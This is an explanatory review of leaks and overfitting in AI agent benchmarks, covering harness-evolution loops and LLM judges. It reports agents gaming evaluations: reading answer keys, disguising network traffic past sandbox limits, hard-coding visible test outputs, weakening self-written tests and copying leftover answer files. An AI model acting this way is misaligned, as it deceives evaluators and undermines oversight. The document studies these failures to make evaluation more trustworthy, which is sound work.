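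Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*, which draws on Reuters, overstates what happened by describing it as an escape from an environment developed by the UK's AI institute. The institute had written the underlying software, but Frontier Security ran the test, and the connection was already open. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, acknowledged the leak but argued that the model's use of it pointed to weaker internal guardrails. Regardless of who was at fault, reading a solution from an answer key does not demonstrate skill in cybersecurity.

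BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web, so testers can't disconnect them from the internet. Anthropic blocks pages known to leak answers and scans the records of runs for what it calls unintended solutions. An improved scan flagged 11 such answers in the results of a team of agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. The agents still answered eight correctly, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. When Anthropic did the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6, five of 11 answers were still correct.

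For its single-agent results, Anthropic marked the newly flagged answers wrong without running the questions again. This takes less compute but probably lowers the score too much, since the agents often found the right answer without the leak.

### When looking things up is fair

Programmers search the web and read a project's history every day, so one could object that a test that allows neither measures an artificial skill. Jain accepts that some tests should measure how well agents use these resources. Whether retrieval inflates a score depends on what the score is supposed to predict.

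It helps to ask whether the information would exist when the agent does the real job. An agent reviewing a new contract would have the company's older agreements but not a lawyer's finished review. An agent fixing a newly reported bug could read the project's earlier changes and documentation, but nobody would have written the fix yet. If a company wants to know how often an agent can repair bugs that may already have a published fix, 87.1% is the more relevant figure for Opus 4.8. For bugs that nobody has solved, 73.0% is closer, though it may be slightly too low because a working agent would also have documentation from the web.

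The same question applies to BrowseComp. It tests how well an agent searches, but someone with a real research question would not find the answer in a benchmark's answer key.

### Closing the leaks, and the cost

The easiest defence is to give the agent a snapshot of the project without any later changes. If testers keep the older history, as Gupta and colleagues did, the agent loses little that it could legitimately use. Cursor's stricter version deletes all history, which is simpler but also removes useful context. Either way, testers also need to check the installed software, since the newer copy of jq was enough to prompt a search.

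Network limits interfere more with the agent's legitimate work. Dan and colleagues let the agent connect only to the server that runs its model. This blocked every attempt to reach a code-hosting site, as well as a request that a Gemini model had disguised as permitted traffic. But an agent without a network can't read online documentation or install a missing component. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a similar ban on web access and notes that the agent then can't open the links and images in some task descriptions. Cursor's approach is less restrictive because it allows access to approved component sites, but those sites may distribute later versions of the software under test that already contain the fix.

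Grading also needs to happen outside the agent's workspace. The original SWE-bench Pro harness ran its tests in the environment where the agent had worked, so anything the agent had altered there could affect the grade. When some agents could not download a component, they built a fake one, and their solutions passed. Dan and colleagues now copy only the agent's code changes into a fresh environment and grade them there, where those solutions fail. This requires a second environment for every run and discards any legitimate setup work outside the code changes. A fake component inside the code changes would still get through, so the team inspects those changes separately.

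Reviewing run records can reveal leaks that nobody anticipated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked for cheating on its cybersecurity tests had attempted it. AISI defines cheating as taking out-of-scope or prohibited actions to complete a task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Asking the models about cheating did not reliably reveal it, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. Reviewers therefore have to examine what an agent did, such as which files it opened and which sites it contacted.

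Automatic rules make this easier but can penalize innocent behavior. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* describes marking a successful run as failed if the agent used either of two common commands for viewing project history, even though the agent might have read only old changes. Rerunning the flagged tasks without the leak, as Anthropic did for some of its BrowseComp results, is fairer but takes more time and computing power.

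Benchmark creators can also write tasks that have no published solution. According to Epoch AI, the company Datacurve did this for DeepSWE by writing new tasks for existing open-source projects and never submitting the solutions to those projects. Agents work on the tasks without internet access. Datacurve had to write each task and its grader by hand, and DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, compared with 731 in the public part of SWE-bench Pro. For an agent that passes 75% of the tasks in either benchmark, the standard error of a single run is about 4.1 percentage points on DeepSWE and 1.6 on SWE-bench Pro.

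## Agents that improve against a benchmark

An AI agent can itself attempt a set of tasks, read the records of its failures, rewrite part of its own software and try again. Most of these loops keep the model's weights fixed and change only the text and code around the model. The simplest loops edit a prompt. Others store lessons in a memory or write skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that the agent opens when they are relevant to a task. In harness evolution, the optimiser may rewrite the whole harness, including the tools and the code that determines when a task is finished.

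An automated loop that improves an agent against a benchmark can overfit much faster than a human engineer. An optimiser that reads every failed attempt can write the answer to a particular task into the prompt, which raises the score on that task.

### What the optimiser should receive

Suppose the contract-review company replaces its engineer with an automatic loop. The team should then limit what the loop receives from each group of contracts:

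| Contracts | What reaches the optimiser | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 120 training | Full records: the agent's steps, its answer, the lawyer's answer and the judge's comments | Diagnosing failures and writing changes |
| 80 development | A pass rate at most, or only "keep" or "reject" | Choosing between versions |
| 100 sealed | Nothing | One final measurement |

In the earlier example, the engineer read the failed reviews of development contracts. An automatic optimiser should not read them, because it could then write rules for those 80 contracts as easily as for the 120.

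Before the final run, the team freezes the agent's prompt, code and skills, and stops it from writing to its memory. Otherwise the agent could carry lessons from one sealed contract to the next, and the team would be measuring a system that kept changing during the test. The team then runs the original and final versions of the agent on the same sealed contracts, with the same number of attempts.

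*Regimes* (2026) describes a loop with a similar selection step. A candidate must first pass the cases the loop already uses for development. The loop then scores it once on separate confirmation cases, with and without the new change, and rejects it if the change lowers the score. Even so, a series of changes too small to distinguish from noise can leave the final system no better than an earlier version. REUSE addresses this problem with an error budget for the whole run.

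How much the final score proves also depends on how the held-out cases differ from the training cases. The robot agent in *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* improved from 28.6% after its first practice round to 95.0% after its fifteenth. In the held-out trials, most objects started only a few centimetres from their usual places, and the tasks were the same. The result shows that the robot's skills still work when objects are moved slightly, but not how well they would work on a new task.

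### Harness evolution on Terminal-Bench

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier studies of harness evolution often searched for better harnesses using test results from the same benchmark tasks on which they reported final scores. Those studies also did not check whether the agent would have done as well with more attempts and an unchanged harness.

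Wang and colleagues made both comparisons on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. They used Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), a published method in which one agent summarises earlier attempts and another edits the harness. They disabled the part of AHE that looks for harnesses already tuned to the benchmark. The starting harness's only tool was a command line.

The held-out comparison divided the benchmark into 45 training tasks, 10 development tasks and 34 test tasks. AHE revised the harness using the training tasks, scores on the development tasks determined which version to keep, and the result was measured on the test tasks.

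| Model | Starting harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

These figures are averages of two runs, so the changes for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini each amount to about one attempt out of 68. Raising the budget from five rounds to ten did not help Opus 4.6, which then scored 63.0%.

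Wang and colleagues interpret this as severe overfitting to the training tasks, but it is at least as likely that AHE found little that helped on any task. Even when they used all 89 tasks for both search and measurement, the success rate of a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. Many of AHE's edits were also general advice, such as producing output early and rechecking the requirements before finishing. Wang and colleagues note that a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks these models can solve.

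The experiment could also have missed a modest improvement. For a single run on 34 tasks, the standard error of the pass rate is about 8 points. Comparing both harnesses on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty, but a true gain of a few points would still be hard to detect. With only ten development tasks, the standard error is about 15 points, so a worse harness could easily have outscored a better one by chance.

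### More attempts with the same harness

Each round of evolution also gives the agent another attempt at the tasks. To separate the effect of evolution from the effect of extra attempts, Wang and colleagues gave four methods five attempts per task, again using all 89 tasks. Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the original harness. In sequential refinement, each attempt builds on a summary of the previous one. Harness evolution revises one harness for all the tasks, and harness scaling revises a separate harness for each task.

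They ran every method with and without access to the benchmark's test results. Without those results, in parallel sampling the model chose which of its attempts was best, and the other methods used their latest answer or harness. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Method | Without test results | With test results, solved in any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt) |
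| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

The rise from 67.6% to 79.0% with harness evolution is not good evidence of a benefit, because five attempts with the unchanged harness solved 82.0% of the tasks. The scores in the right-hand column also depend on having a test that can identify the correct attempt. A company reviewing a new contract has no such test, so the left-hand column is closer to ordinary use. In that column, harness evolution lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%.

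### Gains on long games

Wang and colleagues found large gains on long games, where agents had more room to improve and received detailed feedback as they played. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent must work out the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar visual game. The benchmark scores each level by dividing the number of actions a human needed by the number the agent needed and squaring the result, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as a human scores 25%.

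With a fixed harness, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3% on the 25 public games and GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 21.1%. When the agents could write their own notes, skills and tools during play, the averages rose to 77.5% and 38.2%. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading the symbols on the screen. When it could revise only its notes, it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote one to compare the symbols and cleared all six levels in 256 actions.

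The gains were smaller on five games from another benchmark, EdgeBench. Over 12 hours of play, revising the harness raised the average best score from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4.

All of these scores come from the games on which the agents revised their harnesses. The scores fairly measure how well an agent adapts to a new game, because the agent would also receive the game's feedback in ordinary use. They do not show whether the tools would help in other games. To find out, researchers would have to freeze a harness after some games and test it on others.

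### Loops whose gains carried over

Some loops have produced gains on new tasks. In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly chose 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for the search and kept the other 450 for evaluation. Their method, HarnessCompass, bans edits that name a particular task, test or private piece of the code under repair. The optimiser must check whether each rule would still help with an unfamiliar software library.

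HarnessCompass also asks the agent where the harness got in its way and keeps only the complaints that the record supports. It develops changes to code and changes to instructions separately, then merges them. Zhang and colleagues added these features one at a time, using GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning switched off:

| Harness | 50 search tasks | 450 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0% | 51.6% |
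| AHE | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| HarnessCompass, ban only | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| Ban and agent feedback | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| Complete HarnessCompass | 66.0% | 60.4% |

The complete method gained 12 points on the search tasks and 8.8 on the unseen ones, so about three-quarters of the improvement carried over. For AHE, about a third did. With 450 tasks, a gain of 8.8 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The last two versions in the table had the same search score but differed by 4.6 points on unseen tasks, so a team that looked only at the search tasks could not have known which was better.

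The frozen harness also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on the unseen tasks from 70.2% to 73.6%, although the loop had used only GPT-5.4. But all 500 tasks come from the same 12 Python projects, and 231 of them come from Django, so some of the gain may be specific to these projects.

In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) tried to discourage narrow fixes by mixing different kinds of work. In each of five rounds, a model attempted 12 new tasks from each of five benchmarks, then read the records of its attempts and edited the program that ran it, which began as 49 lines of code. On held-out tasks from these benchmarks, GLM-5.3 gained 5.3 points on average and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5.0, with 95% confidence intervals from about 1 to 9 points. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2.

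Xu also tested GPT-5.6 Sol's harness on five benchmarks that were not used in those rounds. The average score rose by 12.5 points, but about 11 of them came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the score went from 34% to 90%. The original harness often failed there because its searches returned more text than the model could take in, and the new version shortened long outputs. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, within the margin of error. The overall gain therefore came mainly from fixing a basic defect, and OpenAI's own harness, Codex, already scored 93% on BrowseComp-Plus with the same model.

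GPT-5.6 Luna's loss shows why a loop needs a development set. The model had added code that deleted older parts of long conversations, which in some tasks included the user's request. It mistook the resulting failures for useless repetition and deleted even more, cutting the retained text from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Xu's loop had no development set and accepted any version that passed basic engineering checks. Comparing scores on development tasks would have had a good chance of catching such a large loss.

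### Why a repair may not generalise

*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the difference between fixing a known failure and doing better on new tasks. The conditions were deliberately harsh. Each agent began without stored experience and worked through tasks its model had already failed three times. It could learn only from failed attempts and never received scores or correct answers. The study covered ten models and three methods, which stored lessons as memories, skills or harness changes. The tasks included simulated household chores, customer service and web shopping.

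After each update, the agent retried the task that had prompted it. Zhao and colleagues also tested saved versions on held-out tasks with learning switched off. The agents fixed some of their failures, but their held-out scores rose little and sometimes fell. The researchers saw the same pattern when they extended the household experiment to 800 tasks.

Some of the repairs were probably luck. If an agent solves a task one time in five, it has a 51% chance of failing three times in a row, and then a 20% chance of succeeding on the next attempt without having learned anything.

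Many of the stored lessons were also wrong. In a sample of updates that the researchers read, 25% to 53% misidentified the cause of the failure, depending on the model, method and environment. Other lessons had lost an important condition. For example, one agent turned advice to go back before starting a new search into a rule to go back from every results page.

When the researchers kept only lessons they had verified as correct, the agents repaired more failures in all five settings tested. In four of the five, however, the agents still did no better on held-out tasks than agents with no stored experience.

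The researchers found that these lessons were too specific to the task they came from. In the contract example, "this supplier puts its renewal terms in annex B" may be correct, but it helps with only one supplier. "Search every annex for renewal terms" fixes the same failure and can help with other contracts. Retrying the same task can't distinguish the two rules because it succeeds with either one.

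Learning from successful attempts raised held-out scores more than learning from failures, even when the agents received official feedback on their failures or could explore the failed tasks further. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a success demonstrates a complete procedure that works. But the successes came from tasks the model had solved three times out of three, so the easier practice tasks may explain part of the difference. The main results are also weaker evidence about loops like HarnessCompass, which do receive test results.

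### Keeping test material off the optimiser's machine

*EvoSkill v2* (Huang, Nama and Alzubi, 2026) controls which files reach the computer where the optimiser runs, instead of telling the optimiser not to read test cases.

EvoSkill v2 uses three agents. An adaptor first turns the user's description of a benchmark into a fixed list that assigns every task to training, validation or testing. A solver then attempts the tasks, and an optimiser, the evolver, rewrites the solver's skills. The evolver's machine receives only the training attempts, their scores and a folder of training material. The software that coordinates the run never uploads validation or test attempts, or their scores, so the evolver can't read them. Because the list is fixed, the evolver also can't improve its results by moving difficult tasks out of the test group.

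The adaptor could still leak information because it can access the whole dataset and prepares the evolver's folder. Huang and colleagues instructed the adaptor to leave out validation and test material, and checked the folder by hand. They also kept related tasks, such as those that share a reference workbook, in the same group.

On SpreadsheetBench v2, in which agents edit Excel workbooks, the solver made three attempts at each of 104 held-out tasks. It passed 126 of 312 attempts with the evolved skills and 81 of 312 without them. The gains on training tasks were much larger. After two revisions, the solver passed 36 of the 57 training tasks on all three attempts, up from 10. On the 57 validation tasks, the number rose only from 5 to 10.

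EvoSkill v2 keeps every revision instead of using validation scores to choose a version, because Huang and colleagues consider scores from small groups of tasks too noisy. In two rival methods they ran for comparison, every decision to reject a revision depended on the results of two tasks or fewer. Choosing by validation score would have replaced EvoSkill's final spreadsheet skills, which passed 126 held-out attempts, with an earlier version that passed 111. In their other five runs, it would have changed the result by at most one attempt.

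Six runs are too few to settle the question, but GPT-5.6 Luna's loss shows that accepting every revision is risky. A reasonable compromise is to use a small development set only to reject clearly harmful revisions.

Isolation also doesn't protect against a faulty grader. An earlier version of EvoSkill found that the SpreadsheetBench v2 grader compared a workbook's stored values without recalculating the formulas. It wrote a skill instructing the solver to repair the formulas' text but never recalculate them. The evolver found this defect without any test cases, and the skill could also raise the score on a sealed test set that uses the same grader. Huang and colleagues now have the grader recalculate every formula.

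### Hidden tests of combined features

Coding agents often receive tests with a task and can keep editing until their program passes. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied how much passing those tests reveals about the finished program. Its 30 programming tasks range in size from a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of 110,000 lines.

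Visible tests check individual features, and hidden tests mostly check combinations of those features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The researchers subtract the hidden pass rate from the visible pass rate and call the difference the reward hacking gap. Reward hacking means raising a measured score without doing what the developer wants.

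The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps between visible and hidden scores. The 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

One agent clearly gamed the tests. Asked to write a C compiler, it stored the correct outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program chose the table because it selected programs by their scores on the visible tests.

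Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues report that such deliberate exploits were rare. A program with ordinary bugs would also show a gap. Suppose each feature works in 95% of its uses, independently of the others. The program would pass 95% of tests that use one feature but only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of tests that combine five, a gap of 18 points without any gaming. Larger programs have more features that can interact, so their gaps would tend to be larger. Weaker models would also produce larger gaps, as they did in the experiments.

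SpecBench rightly argues that its hidden tests add no new requirements, so a correct program would pass both the visible and hidden sets. But a program can fail the hidden tests because it is faulty, without having been fitted to the visible ones. The benchmark can't separate these causes because its hidden tests are both unseen and more demanding. Adding hidden tests of single features would help separate them. If a program passed 95% of the visible single-feature tests but only 70% of equally difficult hidden ones, the 25-point difference would be evidence of fitting to the visible tests. A further drop on combined features would show that the parts worked poorly together.

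A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for another project is an approximate control, because nobody had tuned it on SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap arose because it failed to reject invalid programs. Agents that used the visible tests, run with the same search program that chose the lookup table, had a median gap of 55 points on this task. Fitting to those tests may explain part of the difference, but their compilers may also have been worse.

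Making some tests of combined features visible reduced the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler. Some agents apparently needed better feedback, while others could not make the features work together even with it.

In an earlier version of the study, agents improved programs for ten problems, such as scheduling and packing, using a limited set of public cases. The study used a larger hidden set to measure the real effect. In 46.8% of the optimisations, the public score improved but the hidden score did not. This is better evidence of fitting to the public cases, although choosing the luckiest of up to 100 versions could produce the same result without any attempt to game the test.

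### Tests that agents write themselves

When a task comes with no tests, an agent may write its own. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* compares an agent's score on its own tests with its performance in a hidden evaluation. The agent uses its own test score to decide what to change, but the hidden results never appear in any file or prompt it can read. A "verifier–deployment gap" exists when the agent's own score stays high while its hidden performance is low, is falling or can't recover.

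The two scores can diverge because the agent controls both the program and the tests. When a test fails, the agent can repair the program or make the test easier, and either change raises its own score. Wang and colleagues recorded an example on Terminal-Bench, where an agent weakened its tests after a program behaved unexpectedly during clean-up. A hidden evaluation can reveal this problem, but blocking the promotion requires a separate gate.

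*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reviewed the evidence behind published claims of self-improvement. Of 90 systems, 81 had an evaluation that was at least partly held out. Only 54 had an evaluation independent of the process that selected the final version, and only 17 used a promotion rule that allowed for noise. These counts are uncertain because repeated classifications agreed only 67% of the time on whether an evaluation was independent of selection.

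*RSIGym* (2026), an environment in which AI agents try to improve other AI systems, describes its scores as not held out, because the agents see the evaluation tasks during development. Its rules forbid training on those tasks, and its audits search the training data for text copied from them. Neither safeguard can show whether a harness tuned to those tasks would work on others.

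## Separating the training judge from the reporting judge

A sealed set can't expose a fault in the judge that scores it. The stock preamble that raised Wahi's explanation score without improving the agent would probably have done the same on sealed contracts. Catching this kind of overfitting requires a second judge. The training judge's scores guide changes to the system, while the reporting judge only measures the result.

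A team can use either judge to score old cases, which it used for improvement, or new ones. The last column gives invented pass rates for the contract agent's explanations before and after a round of optimisation.

| Cases | Judge | Overfitting it can reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Training | None; the optimiser was raising this score | 50% → 90% |
| New | Training | Fitting to the cases | 50% → 82% |
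| Old | Reporting | Fitting to the training judge | 44% → 60% |
| New | Reporting | Both kinds, but not how much of each | 44% → 54% |

With its usual judge, the team would find a gain of 32 points on the sealed contracts, compared with 40 on the development contracts, and might conclude that only 8 points came from fitting the development contracts. With the reporting judge, the gain on the sealed contracts is only 10 points. Comparing gains instead of levels makes sense because the reporting judge may simply be stricter. Here it scored even the starting version 6 points lower.

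A team that has overfitted to its cases needs more cases or more varied ones, but if it has overfitted to its judge, it has to repair or replace the judge.

### New cases with the old judge

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, tested their model on new cases but used the same judge as in training. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, they generated about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical documents, each with its source passage and a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria. They used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which answered the questions without the passage or the rubric. GPT-OSS-20B, which was given both, scored the answers, and these scores provided the reward.

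On questions kept out of training, the average score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. GPT-OSS-20B, the judge used in training, also awarded these scores. The gain is good evidence that the model did not just memorize its training questions, but the model may have learned what GPT-OSS-20B tends to reward. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge this, and had no human graders or other judges to compare with. Hiding the rubric from the model doesn't rule this out, because training used 2,048 scored answers per step, and a model can learn a judge's habits from scores alone.

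They also tested the model on four benchmarks with fixed answer keys, where writing style can't raise the score. It gained 0.9 points on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, 2.8 on MATH, and 8.7 and 8.1 on two versions of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Some of the improvement therefore seems real. But these are different tasks, so they can't show how much of the 45.6-point gain another judge would have confirmed. The GPQA scores also started at about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, so part of those gains may come from the model learning to answer in the expected form.

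### When the training score rises and the reference score falls

The best-known study of this problem is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023). A reward model learns to score answers, usually from human preferences, and another model then trains to earn high scores from it. Gao and colleagues tracked the score from a separate "gold" reward model as a reference. According to the summary in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the gold score rises, peaks and then falls as optimisation continues.

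A simple equation from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, helps to explain the pattern. They write the judge's score as

$$J = r + B + \varepsilon$$

where *r* is the true quality of the answer, *B* is whatever the judge's biases add, and ε is noise. The optimiser raises *J* and has no reason to care which part it raises. Early in training, better answers may be the easiest way to do it. Once further improvement becomes hard, raising *B* may be easier, even at some cost to *r*.

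Yang and colleagues found the same rise and fall with a language model as the judge. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on medical questions, using GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the model's answers to a different medical benchmark. Both scores rose at first, but the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the score from GPT-4o mini climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell by 21.5 points from its peak.

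The falling score is better evidence of overfitting than the size of the gap. A consistently stricter judge could explain the gap, but not why one score fell while the other rose. However, Claude's own errors may have grown as the style of the answers changed. When Yang and colleagues randomly left out about half of the rubric criteria at each training step, the decline on science questions shrank to 16.4 points.

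Wang, Hao and colleagues avoided some of this uncertainty by adding the bias themselves. Their training judge gave a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise, so they could always calculate the score without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus, in one case after 68 training steps and in another after 478. It tended to learn this sooner when the favored feature often appeared in good answers anyway.

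An outside benchmark can miss the damage if its judge can be fooled in the same way as the training judge. After training on instruction-following tasks, the model that had received the self-praise bonus scored 23.7% on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3% for a model trained without it. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising model scored higher, with 10.5 against 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favored the same habits as the training judge.

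### What counts as a new judge

Using a different model as the reporting judge is often not enough, because it may receive the same faulty rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested the judge model and the rubric separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three reference judges from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same rubrics to answers on held-out questions.

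At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training judge were rejected by all three reference judges. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, was much less exploitable, and the share stayed between 15% and 28% without growing. A common error was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

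The rubric was still a problem. When the three reference judges used the rubric, they preferred the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, and very little penalized errors or padding. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing such defects before training begins. For reporting, a team can also have its judge compare answers overall, without the training rubric.

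The judge should also not be closely related to the model it scores. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how strongly judges favored a model that had learned from another model's synthetic data. The bias was 23.6% when the judge had generated the data, 19.3% when the generator had learned from the judge, 8.9% when judge and generator belonged to the same model series, and 2.8% when they came from different series. A team that fine-tunes its agent on answers from one company's model should therefore be wary of using that company's models as reporting judges.

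*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies one way that using related models as judges can mislead. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would give that answer itself, and models from the same company are especially likely to give the same wrong answers. Judges in the study overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated that of stronger ones.

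### Wahi's prompt-editing loops

Wahi's field report describes such problems in daily use. Over several months, language models revised prompts based on scores that often came from other language models. Nine of the ten test suites covered contracts and legal documents, and one covered code quality. Each suite had between 9 and 100 cases.

In an early version, the optimiser was supposed to improve the code-quality judge but replaced its whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the scoring software couldn't read, and the software silently recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. Those ratings happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop promoted the broken prompt until a person noticed.

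Wahi then divided diagnosis, editing, review and execution among separate models, so that none could both propose a change and apply it. Only the coordinating agent can open files or run tests, and the other three never receive a held-out case. Simple automatic checks override the reviewer, for example by rejecting an edit that adds more than one example or tells the agent to search files.

Over roughly 50 rounds, the automatic safeguards blocked or reversed 13 changes. The reviewer had approved six of these, which then lowered the pass rate, in one suite from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewer is a language model reading text written to get its approval, and it can't determine from that text how the agent will behave. After a rejection, the editing model gets up to three attempts, with the reviewer's earlier objections available to it. Wahi acknowledges that an edit approved on the third attempt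 may be an improvement, or may only be more likely to get approval.

Rewriting the code-quality judge's instructions with tighter definitions, limits on scores and added checking steps made little difference, leaving its agreement with the reference ratings between 42.6% and 46.3%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. This comparison needs repeating because the gain was only five directories out of 54, based on one run of each version.

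Some agents scored 47 out of 47 on a test suite by copying the expected answers from files left over from earlier tests. The copying was discovered because one case was badly written. It required the agent to flag the full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which no sensible reviewer would do. Without the leftover files or any tools, the score was 68.1%. In five other suites, agents scored 100% with the files and between 35.3% and 88.9% without them. Part of the drop may have come from losing the tools, because some agents got stuck when their prompts told them to read a file they couldn't open.

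Wahi now plants an unpassable case in test suites so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. This works even if nobody knows how the answers leaked. It would still miss an agent that copied most answers but got the planted one wrong. The planted case must also stay out of the failures the optimiser reads, or the optimiser may teach the agent to flag full stops.

The report has one author, and all the models came from one family. Each pass rate comes from a single run. Seven of the ten suites had fewer than 20 cases and so had no held-out group. Wahi considers only one held-out group, with 19 contracts, large enough to interpret, and the same judge scored both that group and the cases that guided the edits. The gain on that group is some evidence that the prompt did not memorize particular contracts, but the prompt may still have learned the judge's preferences. The study establishes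 that these failures happen, but not how often they do.

### What the reporting judge may pass on

A reporting judge turns into a second training judge if its comments reach the optimiser. Nothing in its judge context should get through, and neither should anything it writes about individual cases:

- **Cases.** The optimiser could write rules for these particular contracts.
- **Reference answers.** It could copy them into the prompt or the agent's memory.
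- **Rubric text.** It could satisfy each criterion in the cheapest way, as the models trained by Mahmoud and colleagues apparently did.
- **Written explanations.** "Failed because the answer gives no deadline" discloses a criterion and much of a case.

The optimiser may receive at most an occasional total score, since each total that influences a decision reduces the test's value. It should receive nothing from the final measurement until the work is over.

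Information from training can also sway the reporting judge, so it shouldn't receive the optimiser's account of what it changed, the training judge's verdicts, or a label showing which answer came from the newer version. It should score each case in a fresh context, without its verdicts on earlier ones.

These restrictions have a drawback, because written feedback can help development. *JET* used a judge to guide the rewriting of programs that shop on a simulated website. Programs developed with the judge's scores and written diagnostics earned an average reward of 0.687 on new tasks, compared with 0.661 for scores alone, though with so few runs the difference could be chance. It is sensible to let the training judge give detailed written feedback on the development cases and to withhold the reporting judge's feedback.

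*JET* followed this arrangement. The researchers developed the judge on clothing purchases with known rewards, then froze it before using it to guide a search on other products. They withheld the website's true rewards for those products from the search and used them only to check the results afterwards. Starting from a basic program, the search reached a true reward of 0.79 on new tasks, compared with 0.70 when a judge with a fixed rubric guided it.

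### Keeping judge tuning off the benchmark

Judges need held-out cases of their own. Wahi's code-quality judge did much worse outside the 15 directories used to tune it. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took more care with SeekJudge, a judge for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It examines an agent's screenshots and gives the attempt seven scores, such as how much of the task the agent completed. A small statistical model combines these into a single score.

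An AI coding agent wrote the judge's two main prompts by trial and error, and the researchers made sure it never scored its drafts against benchmark labels. It used about 20 human-labelled task attempts to tune the prompt that defines success. For the prompt that specifies what to look for in the screenshots, it used GPT-5.5's descriptions of about 1,000 attempts. The 10,905 tasks in the judge's training data shared no goals with the benchmarks.

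The separation was incomplete, because Wan and colleagues fitted the small statistical model to labels from the same three benchmarks they used to report results. To check for overfitting, they divided the benchmark data into five parts and scored each part with a version of the model fitted to the other four. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed successes and false ones, fell by 0.7 and 0.5 points on two benchmarks and rose by 1.6 on the third. The statistical model had only seven inputs, so it could memorize little of the data.

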